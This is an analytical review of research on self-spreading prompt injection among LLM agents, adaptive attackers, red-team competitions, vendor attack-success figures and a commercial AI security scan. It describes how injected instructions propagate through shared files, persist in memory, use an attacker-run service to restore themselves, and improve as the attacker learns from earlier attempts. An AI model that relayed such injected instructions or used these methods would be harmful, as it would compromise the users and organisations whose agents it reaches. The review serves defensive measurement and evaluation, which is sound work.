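*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes a scenario in which many agents carry a dormant instruction until a later message activates it. The scenario is called "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns a trusted army against the people it was protecting. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete case up to 5 August 2026.

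In the example, networked agents can write messages or shared data, while more isolated agents use only some of what the networked ones produce. The table gives the expected number of new infections that one infected agent causes.

| Infected agent | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, since the within-class numbers, 0.75 and 0.45, are both below 1. But starting from one networked agent, the expected number of new infections is 1.15 in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The growth factor per generation settles at 1.092, which is the spectral radius of the table. It exceeds 1 because the product of the two cross-infection numbers (0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22) is greater than the product of the amounts by which the within-class numbers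 fall short of 1 (0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14).

Matsuoka then supposes that a company isolates messages, checks imported files and removes infected agents faster. The four numbers fall to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the growth factor falls to 0.381. One infected networked agent would then lead to about 0.7 further infections before the outbreak ended.

Matsuoka makes clear that all eight numbers are assumptions. Measuring one would require knowing how often the two kinds of agent are in contact, how long an infected agent stays active, and how often the attack arrives, works and persists. So the example is evidence that a company should examine its agents' connections as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any real company is above the threshold.

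The threshold also describes only an average. With a growth factor of 1.092, infections take about eight generations to double. If the number of infections each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution, an outbreak starting from one networked agent still has about an 83% chance of dying out.

Branching models leave out some ways a compromise can reach many agents quickly. If every agent installs the same poisoned update, half the system can fail in a single step without any agent infecting another.

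### Where the attack enters

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, replaced random meetings with a fixed topology. In their model, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted a false claim by round *t*, *β* is the chance that one infected sender passes it on, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. A clean agent stays clean only if every infected sender fails, so

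*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages *i* reads. The early-growth condition is *βρ* > *δ*, with *ρ* the spectral radius of the table of connections. For five agents, *ρ* is 2 if four of them exchange messages only with a hub, and 4 if everyone reads everyone.

To fit the model, the researchers gave one agent in a group of five a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four topologies. The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed ones. This close fit is limited evidence for the model, because they fitted two parameters to only four data points per topology. The fitted *δ* was between 0 and 2.5%, so the test provides almost no information about recovery. When they fitted the same model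 to records of actual attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 points.

The growth condition can also mislead in a one-way chain. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the codeword had reached 92% of the agents in the chain by the fifth round. The condition concerns self-sustaining growth, and a short chain can fail completely without it. Four payment agents working in a fixed sequence form such a chain. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor.

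The entry point made a large difference in systems with a central hub. In tests of two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a planted error that started at the hub infected every agent, while one that started at an outer agent infected 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. An average over random starting points would hide most of this gap. Topology doesn't explain everything, since both frameworks had a hub but the recorded attacks corrupted the final output about 42% of the time in CrewAI and almost always in LangGraph.

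A short test can make slow spread look like no spread. A message filter cut the fitted transmission rate *β* in LangGraph from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents infected at the end of the run fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate with the filter was zero, so the model predicts that the infection would have kept spreading in a longer run.

### How far a chain runs

Some experiments measure depth, the number of hops an attack makes from one agent to the next. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains for up to five hops each. When agents had to write out the attack text themselves, each hop succeeded 74% of the time and chains averaged 3.0 hops. When agents instead passed on a link to a ready-made software add-on, the text didn't degrade, each hop succeeded 96% of the time and chains averaged 4.8 hops.

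An average of 4.8 out of a possible 5 mostly reflects the limit, because many of these chains were still going when they reached it. If the chance of surviving each hop stayed constant, half the chains would last about 2 hops at 74% and about 17 hops at 96%. The chance probably changes for text that agents rewrote, because the wording became vaguer with each copy.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured chains in 36 simulated groups of people, some at work and some in private life. Each person had a personal AI assistant with a private memory, and each group had between 3 and 12 assistants. The assistants could not message one another and could affect each other only when one wrote a file that another read. One assistant in each group started with an infected file.

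| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching a second assistant in a chain | Runs reaching a fourth | Estimated chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

In the last column, chains count as censored if they were still active when a run ended or had no assistants left to infect. This happened in 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs in which the attack took hold.

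An assistant that read an infected file usually became infected, with rates from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, partly because infected assistants often wrote new files without the attacker's text. In this setting, limited exposure to infected files curbed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

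The chain lengths in the two experiments don't show how fast a whole system fails. An infection can travel eight hops while most of the network stays uninfected, or it can reach every agent in one hop if they all read the first infected agent's messages.

### Exponential or steady growth

The file-sharing study also included three larger settings, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three infected files at the start. Each model had one run in each setting. Across these settings, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% with the other two models.

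The number of infected assistants rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, or one every two to three steps with GPT-5.6 Luna. After 20 steps, the average infected share was 28% for Luna and 36% to 43% for the other models. In the random-pair model, with perfect transmission and no recovery, an outbreak would grow from three of 30 agents to 15 in about five rounds.

Much of the difference comes from the schedule. In the random-pair model, all agents talk in every round. In the file-sharing settings, 30 people gave their assistants about 190 tasks over 60 steps, so each assistant acted only about once every ten steps. An infected assistant can't infect another until its user asks it to write a file and another user asks their assistant to read it. The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was also ten steps, which the researchers attribute mainly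 to the schedule.

A few files and assistants caused most of the spread. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. In one run, one file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. When new assistants read a popular file at a steady rate, infections grow steadily, because the number of readers per step doesn't rise as more assistants become infected.

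Still, the experiment doesn't rule out exponential growth in larger networks. Each assistant infected in the first 15 steps infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. In a branching process, that is enough for exponential growth while most assistants are clean. But going from 3 infected assistants to 30 takes only a little over three doublings, and clean assistants begin to run out during the last one or two. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over such a short range.

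Suppose two systems each start with three infected agents. In the first, infections double every ten steps until half the agents are infected. In the second, a single source infects one more agent every two steps, regardless of the system's size.

| Agents in the system | Steps to half, if infections double every 10 steps | Steps to half, with one new infection every 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 24 |
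| 3,000 | 90 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 174 | about 1,000,000 |

With 30 agents, a compromise spreads to half of each system in almost the same time, but with a million agents, one system takes thousands of times as long as the other. A real organisation would probably fall between the two, because a company with 100 times as many employees also exchanges far more files. A forecast therefore requires data that a 30-agent test can't provide on how contacts increase with size, such as how many different people open a typical shared file.

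As with attempts, converting steps into hours requires knowing how long each one takes, and the definition of a step varies by study. A step is a round of paired chats in *Agent Smith*, a round of messages in *From Spark to Fire*, and a slot in a work schedule in the file-sharing study. In *AgentWorm*, it is a cycle in which each agent contacts five others. Each contact in the underlying trials allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns, so one cycle could involve up to 120 turns per agent. Busy agents might finish a cycle in an hour, but agents that chat only occasionally could take weeks. A company could estimate the length of a step from its own message and file logs.

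A pause in an outbreak can be mistaken for its end. In one file-sharing run, the infections descended from one of the starting files stopped for 23 steps and then resumed, because infected files were still in circulation. Clearing the assistants' memories would not end such an outbreak, since the next person to open one of the files could restart it. The recovery rate in an SIS model therefore has to account for files as well as agents.

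### Conditions behind the high figures

In the larger file-sharing settings, the researchers designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out early nor trivially reach everyone, and every assistant was reachable through at least two independent files. These features made wide spread possible. The range of 60–100% therefore describes what can happen in a well-connected group, and the experiment gives no estimate of how many real groups are that well connected.

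The researchers also tuned the attack to each model in advance, on separate practice settings. This took 109 practice runs and less than $2 in model fees for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs, and left it out of the main results. The published rates therefore cover only models for which tuning had already found an attack that spread. The researchers also measured these rates from the first infected file. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring time to failure by the attacker's total effort, which would include the practice runs.

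In this study, "infected" usually means that an assistant's memory contained the attacker's goal. Many of the goals were harmless, such as recording that the user prefers a certain soft drink. When the researchers used only goals that would damage security, the share of assistants infected in the small groups fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The drop was larger in long chains, where the share of runs in which the infection reached a fourth assistant fell from 24% to 8% for Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek.

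The definition of success also matters in *AgentWorm*, where it can make a defence look more effective than it is. The paper counted a trial as a success only if the new agent stored the attack text, carried out the attacker's command and passed the text on. Restricting which commands agents could run cut this success rate to zero, but the share of agents that passed the text on fell only from 76% to 70%. The restriction stopped the harm from that particular command, but the attack text kept spreading.

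Running the agents' tools in an isolated container, known as a sandbox, stopped the spread completely in the tests. None of the 82 valid public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled sandboxing, though most were templates or backups rather than files from active systems. The researchers expect slower spread in real use than in their tests, partly because people might notice suspicious requests and agents would also be handling ordinary messages.

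The main file-sharing results also depended on a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent each new file to this service, which restored the full attack text before the file went to anyone else. This works only if assistants can send data to unfamiliar internet addresses. OpenClaw, which also ran the assistants in this study, allows that by default, but a company could block it by allowing only approved addresses.

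*Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a test without the service in 30 of the small groups. The attack fully infected 21% of assistants, meaning they kept both the attacker's goal and the instructions for passing it on. With the service, it fully infected between 32% and 73%. The comparison is imperfect because the test without the service used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a smaller search for an effective attack.

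Without the service, the attack infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. Most of the loss occurred because infected assistants left the attack text out of the files they wrote, in 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The researchers regard these results as a lower limit, since a longer search might find an attack that survives copying better. They didn't test the attack without the service in the 30-assistant settings, so how fast it would spread in a larger group is unknown.

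## Tests in which the attacker adapts

Most of the attacks so far were written in advance, but a real attacker can learn from a failed attempt and try something else. In tests with an adaptive attacker, each new attempt likewise depends on how the system responded to earlier ones. The results mean little without the attack budget, which is how many attempts, rounds, hours or dollars the attacker is allowed. The same system can look almost unbreakable after one attempt and fail on most tasks after sixty.

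### Fifteen rounds against an agent with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents 21 scenarios. Each gives an agent a job, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to customers, and lets the attacker control one piece of text that the agent reads. A language model plays the attacker for up to 15 rounds, and after each round it sees the agent's answer and feedback from the scoring program. The defending agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds. A company would face the same situation if its document reader opened each invoice in a new session while one fraudster kept sending invoices.

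Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests for every combination of attacker, defender and scenario, or 945 in all. Counting only the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. By round 15 the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (An earlier conference abstract by Jain and colleagues put the range at 8.3% to 19.0%.)

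The table pools the three defenders. The last column is the average hazard per round since the row above.

| Rounds allowed | Successful attacks, out of 945 | Share | Hazard per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 0.5% |

The height of such a curve gives the share of contests lost within a given number of rounds, and its slope indicates how many more would be lost in a few extra rounds. Here the hazard jumped once the attacker had a reply to learn from, then fell, but stayed well above zero. Jain and colleagues chose the 15-round limit to save computing costs, so the share lost could exceed 11.4% in a longer test.

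The ranking of two models can also change with the number of rounds. After ten rounds Opus had lost slightly more contests than GPT-5.4 (7.3% against 6.7%), and after 15 it had lost fewer, though chance could easily explain gaps this small. The scoring rule can also affect the ranking: a broader check, which looked for forbidden text anywhere in the answer, raised the number of successes from 108 to 152 and made Opus look worse than GPT-5.4.

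To find out whether the attacker was learning or just getting more tries, Jain and colleagues took away its record of earlier rounds in some contests on three scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none without it, even though it had the same 15 attempts.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the opposite in a test of jailbreaks that also had to get past a monitor. Over up to ten turns, an attacker that saw its earlier results did no better than one that repeated the first turn independently. The results may differ because of how often a first attempt works. First attempts almost never worked for Jain and colleagues' attackers, who needed information to succeed. In the Gemini test, a single turn worked about one time in five, so starting over may have been more effective than revising a failed attempt. Testers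 have to try both methods to find the higher success rate.

In another set of contests, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its instructions still described a defender without memory, but when Jain and colleagues corrected the instructions, the attacker's success rate fell further, to 15%.

### How much repetition alone can explain

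*BrowseSafe++* (2026) allows more attempts, up to 64 per task. It tests seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, starting each task with a prewritten injection and then allowing revised ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the first, shows the share of tasks that 64 attempts would break if every attempt on every task succeeded independently at the first attempt's rate. This is an upper limit for repetition without improvement, which would break fewer tasks if they differed in difficulty.

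| Agent's model | First attempt | Up to 64 attempts | Most that repetition alone could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 32% |

The later attempts against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 must have been better than the first, but more attempts of the same quality could explain the whole rise for Sonnet 5. The first column is also nearly useless for choosing a model, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally strong there, while Sonnet 5, which resisted attacks best in the end, looks several times weaker than either.

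Success also depended on the goal of the attack. Attacks meant to change the agent's answer eventually succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks, but attacks that required it to change something in an application succeeded on only 8%. The second figure is more relevant to a company with a payments agent.

*IterInject* (2026) reports an average number of iterations that leaves out cases where the attack failed, as does the queries-to-first-success measure described earlier. The average was 6.2 iterations against GLM-5.1, where the attack worked in only 86 of 248 cases.

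### Competitions with human attackers

The largest test with human attackers was a month-long public competition in the spring of 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models about 1.8 million times. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, with rules such as never showing one patient another patient's records. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about one in 29. Every model broke its rules in every kind of setting.

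The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per target behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

However, these queries came from a set of attacks already known to work, which people had needed 1.8 million attempts to build. An attacker would probably need far more than ten queries unless they could copy published attacks.

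A newer competition produced lower rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, with 8,648 successes. The UK and US government AI institutes helped design the competition. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 2025 is weak evidence of progress, because this competition allowed only injections through outside content and usually required the agent's final reply to conceal the attack. The successes amount to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging.

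For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The count includes people using a trick that had already worked on one scenario to break the next, so the proportional rise does not show that every attempt had the same chance of success. The pattern is different for the first failure in each scenario. Opus 4.5 had no failures in 24 of its 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

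A recorded success may also be partly luck. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, and many failed. Jain and colleagues replayed theirs three times each and got the same result in 67% of trials.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's include attack success rates by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the 2025 figures in the table, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The later figures come from VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.8 and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security company Gray Swan ran both competitions.

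| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
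| | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6%, which is close to that estimate, and 63%, which is far below it. The mismatch is greater for Opus 4.6. At a constant 17.8% per attempt, the success rate would have reached 79% within eight attempts, but it took 200. As with CAISI's hijacking tasks, some cases must have been much easier to break than others.

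Comparing models down the table is a risky way to measure progress. On the coding rows, Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.6, most likely because it faced a stronger attacker. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, since both figures come from the same test with the same budget. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with the same attackers being able to break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

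### Stronger attackers

A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that under 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tested seven models on 100 new scenarios with an automated attacker made up of 16 cooperating agents. They changed only the model that ran the attacker.

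Against Gemini 4 Argon, attackers running on three weaker Gemini models never succeeded within 150 queries. A tester with only those three models would have reported an attack success rate of zero, with an upper limit of about 3%. An attacker running on Argon itself broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of 320. Its success rate showed no sign of levelling off, and it broke almost a quarter of the scenarios left after the first 150 queries in the next 170.

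*David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which one agent attacks another, found that training greatly improved the attacker's success rate. On very difficult tasks, an untrained attacker succeeded on 1.7% of attempts and a trained one on 67%. Training reduced the expected number of attempts needed for a first success from 52.3 to 1.3, though the second figure covers only tasks the attacker could solve. The trained attacker still failed after ten attempts on about a fifth of the tasks.

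Even attackers of similar general ability can have very different success rates. In Jain and colleagues' contests, Opus won 16.8% of the time as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 only 5.4%. Some of the difference may reflect willingness more than skill, because models sometimes refuse to write attacks. In an open contest that Jain and colleagues held, every team had to use the same small model, but success rates varied by 23 percentage points depending on the software each team had built around the attacker.

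Knowing more about the target also helps the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues let a mid-strength attacker read the defender's private reasoning, its success rate within 150 queries rose from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0% to 8% against Argon. Learning from other scenarios helped more. Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash was about 65% with a fixed list of strategies and 95% when it could add to the list after each success. With the growing list, the 100 scenarios were no longer independent trials, and each result depended partly on when the scenario was run.

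It is harder to say how much pay matters, because nobody has run the same competition with different prizes. The 2025 competition had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. Someone trying to redirect a $50,000 supplier payment has much more reason to keep going. The prizes also rewarded the number and speed of successes, which may have encouraged participants to reuse whatever worked.

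Stopping rules also distort the results. An automated test usually stops at the first success or at a fixed limit, so its unbroken cases are censored in a simple way. Competitors can stop whenever they like, so a model that seems too hard may get fewer attempts from people who might eventually have broken it. Gray Swan hid the models' names to even out the attention they got, but participants could still switch between models freely.

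An adaptive test therefore gives a lower limit on what a better attacker could do with the same access and at least the same budget, but not on how often a deployed system will fail. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and their attacker only had to trigger a harmless but irrelevant action, which a model may resist less than a theft. Dziemian and colleagues' participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a fraudster who sends an invoice to a company cannot do.

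### Thousands of successes, few techniques

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the model to resist them. In a test published in November 2026, a bigger collection seemed to give a weaker defence, though it ought to give a stronger one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen.

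| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst success rate against the retrained model | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The extra successes were probably mostly reworded versions of the same few techniques. He and colleagues checked this by having a language model sort each collection of attacks into techniques as it grew. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. A collection that kept gaining relevant techniques should score higher over time. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals. A third tool, which the researchers designed to seek out new techniques, reached about 0.60.

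The evidence for repetition is stronger than the evidence that it weakened the defence. The worst rates amount to 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In three other comparisons, with a different model or training method, the gaps were one or two tasks, and one gap favoured PISmith. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard on the defender. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

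Still, the counting problem clearly affects the other studies. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack that differed by one character still counted as new. When they grouped successful attacks by similarity, they found 63 near-copies, all from one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. Their count also merges only exact copies. There were none, so all 108 successes counted as distinct, and the ratios do not measure how many techniques the attackers had.

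One way to estimate the effective number of techniques is to write *q*ᵢ for the share of successes that use technique *i* and calculate

1 / (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … ).

If ten techniques are equally common, the result is 10. If 900 of 1,000 successful attacks use one technique and the other 100 are spread evenly over ten more, the result is about 1.2. A success rate based on this second collection mostly measures that one technique, even though the collection contains 11.

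This calculation needs an agreed list of techniques, and *AutoPI* (2026) observes that there isn't one for prompt injection. One tester could sort 1,000 attacks into five techniques, and another could sort the same attacks into fifty. If testers published the number of techniques and their sorting rule, readers could at least compare results from the same tester.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates how often an attacker would succeed against weakly defended models in ten tries. Ten fresh attempts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, and sending one prompt ten times would do so 93.6% of the time. The chance that a model resists all ten tries is therefore 16 times higher when the attacker repeats one prompt (6.4% versus 0.4%).

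### From one agent to a team

All these tests targeted a single agent. Kurakin and colleagues' 16 agents were on the attacking side, and *David vs. Goliath* has one agent on each side. The results can still apply to the first step of an attack on a team, such as getting a false account number past the document reader.

Adding a second step greatly lowers the chance of success for an attacker with one attempt, but it helps much less against an attacker with hundreds. For example, if the reader accepts a forged invoice 10% of the time and the checker independently approves 10% of those, the checker cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 1%.

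| Attempts | Reader fooled at least once | Money lost at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% |

The checker mostly delays a patient attacker. The delay is useful if somebody notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender, so a team that reports a budget curve should also record when the system's owners would have raised an alarm.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it gives the attacker the same chances on every attempt, whether or not the attacker can learn from earlier ones. An outsider who sends forged invoices sees only whether the money arrives. If it doesn't, the outsider can't tell whether the reader spotted the forgery, the checker stopped the payment, or the planner lost the file. Jain and colleagues' attackers could read every answer, but they made no progress in the contests where they had no record of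 earlier rounds. A team that reveals little about its inner workings might resist attack for longer than its members' separate curves suggest.

Memory could help either the defender or the attacker. A checker that remembers ten suspicious invoices from one supplier should be harder to fool with the eleventh, as the comparison of defenders with and without memory suggests. But shared memory can also carry an attacker's text from one attempt to the next. Measuring the net effect would require an adaptive test on a connected team, run with and without shared memory.

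## Security scans of company AI systems

Most of the experiments so far used systems that researchers built for the purpose. Security companies test the AI systems that businesses have set up for themselves, and some report how long those systems take to fail. The best-known figure comes from the cloud-security company Zscaler, whose *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (January 2026) found that half the systems tested had a first "critical failure" within 16 minutes.

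Zscaler attacked AI systems at more than 25 companies and described the results in a four-page case study, part of a report mostly about how companies' employees use AI. It launched about 222,000 attacks, of which about 199,000 "completed successfully without error", meaning that they ran properly, whether or not they broke anything. Within 1 hour 27 minutes, 90% of the systems had failed critically, the fastest in one second. Every system had at least one critical failure, and at 72% of the companies the first test found one.

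Bias had the highest failure rate at 49%, followed by off-topic answers (47%), manipulation (45%) and the handling of competitors (45%). Among the ten categories with the highest rates, privacy violations (33%) and phishing (30%) came last.

### What "critical" covers

Zscaler does not define "critical failure", but the manual for its scanning software offers some clues. The case study doesn't name the tool it used, but its categories and attack strategies have the same names as those in the manual, which suggests it used this software. Zscaler acquired the scanner when it bought the start-up SPLX (SiliconANGLE, *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection*, 2025).

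The scanner runs "probes", each a set of attacks that test for one kind of weakness. According to Zscaler's *Probe Settings*, every probe has a risk priority of low, medium, high or critical, with defaults that depend on the type of system. Customers can change these priorities, according to Zscaler's *Probe Overview*. If a critical failure means any failure on a critical-priority probe, the same answer could count as critical at one company and minor at another.

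Some of the categories test business rules. The competitor probe in Zscaler's *Business Alignment* group asks about rival firms and checks that the system doesn't favour them or refer customers to them. A bank's chatbot would fail if it recommended another bank, which would be embarrassing but not a security breach. A more serious probe in the same group tries to make the system approve refunds or contracts without authority.

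The breakdown by area also suggests that some critical failures had little to do with security. Zscaler found security problems in 64 "pairs" (67%), safety problems in 61 and business-rule problems in 57. The percentages imply 95 pairs in total, but Zscaler doesn't explain what a pair is. If each pair is one system at one company, about a third of the systems had no security failure, though every system had a critical failure. Alternatively, Zscaler may not have tested every system for security.

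Some of the "attacks" may not have been hostile. Zscaler's manual describes a "basic user" mode, which sends the kind of messages an ordinary customer might send. The case study doesn't report how many of the 222,000 attacks were of this kind, or how often biased and off-topic answers occurred without an attack.

### What the clock measures

The case study also does not define when timing starts. According to the manual, the scanner runs its probes one after another. The customer sets the maximum number of requests per minute and can make the scanner send them one at a time instead of in parallel. The software timestamps each result when it judges it. The recorded time therefore probably includes the system's response time and the scanner's judging time, and perhaps a wait in the queue before the scan began.

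The order of the probes also affects how soon a system fails. If the fifth probe looks for a system's only critical weakness, the system can't fail until the first four have finished, however weak it is.

The median of 16 minutes to a first critical failure seems long given the high failure rates. If each attack independently had a 40% chance of causing a critical failure, 64% of systems would fail by the second attack, and only about 0.6% would survive ten (0.6^10). A 16-minute median would then mean about eight minutes per attack. Zscaler completed up to about 8,000 attacks per company, which would take about six weeks at that pace if each company had one system.

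The scanner was almost certainly faster than that, so either critical failures must have been much rarer than failures in general, or the scanner must have run the probes that could cause them late. The table shows, for three scanning speeds, the chance of a critical failure per attack that would produce a median time of 16 minutes to the first critical failure. It assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to cause a critical failure.

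| Attacks completed per minute | Attacks in 16 minutes | Chance of a critical failure per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 160 | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.043% |

A system in the bottom row is about a hundred times as resistant as one in the top row, so the number of minutes may depend on the scanner at least as much as on the systems.

In the 72% figure, "first test" more likely means a whole batch of attacks, which the manual calls a test run, than a single attack. If it meant a single attack, most companies would have had a critical failure within seconds, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 16 minutes. A company that failed its first test could therefore have withstood hundreds of attacks before one worked. However, Zscaler's comment that most organisations "fail immediately" doesn't fit this reading.

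The gap between the median and the 90% point contains some information about the hazard. With a constant hazard that is the same for every system, a median of 16 minutes would put the 90% point at

16 × ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 53 minutes.

The reported figure is 87 minutes, so either the systems differed or the hazard fell during the scans. For example, both reported figures would fit if half the systems had a median of about 8 minutes and the other half a median of about 37. But equally weak systems would produce the same result if the scanner attacked half of them more than four times as fast as the rest. Chance could also explain the gap, since with only 25 systems and a constant hazard, one this wide would occur roughly one time in fifteen.

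The one-second failure is another sign of variation, because under the same constant hazard, the chance that at least one of 25 systems would fail in the first second is about 2%.

### Whose systems, and how many

Zscaler gives the number of companies only as "25+" and doesn't say how many systems it tested. If it tested 25 systems and all of them failed, up to about 11% of similar systems could still be free of critical failures, and the 87-minute figure would depend on the two or three slowest systems.

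It is also unclear how Zscaler chose the companies. They may have been customers who asked for a scan, perhaps because they suspected a problem. According to the manual, customers can label a system as in development, staging or production, but the case study doesn't separate finished products from prototypes.

The sample sizes printed on one chart can't all be right. The chart compares eight attack strategies, with failure rates from 10% to 60%, and lists a sample size of 135,443 for each. That would add up to almost 1.1 million attacks, about five times the total. The accompanying text also contradicts the chart by giving single-message attacks the largest sample.

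Two corrections seem possible, but neither clearly fits. If 135,443 is the total for all eight strategies, about 64,000 completed attacks are missing. If it is the number of single-message attacks, their 60% failure rate would raise the overall rate to at least 44%. That is possible only if most of the attacks belonged to the seven categories with failure rates of 43% or more. The mistake is probably a labelling error and does not directly affect the 16-minute figure, but it undermines Zscaler's conclusion from the chart that the simplest attacks work best.

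The case study gives no evidence that any of the systems had more than one agent. According to the manual, the scanner usually tests conversational applications, such as customer-service chatbots, although it can also connect to agent platforms or directly to a language model. The 16-minute figure therefore can't be used to estimate how long four payment agents would withstand an attack.

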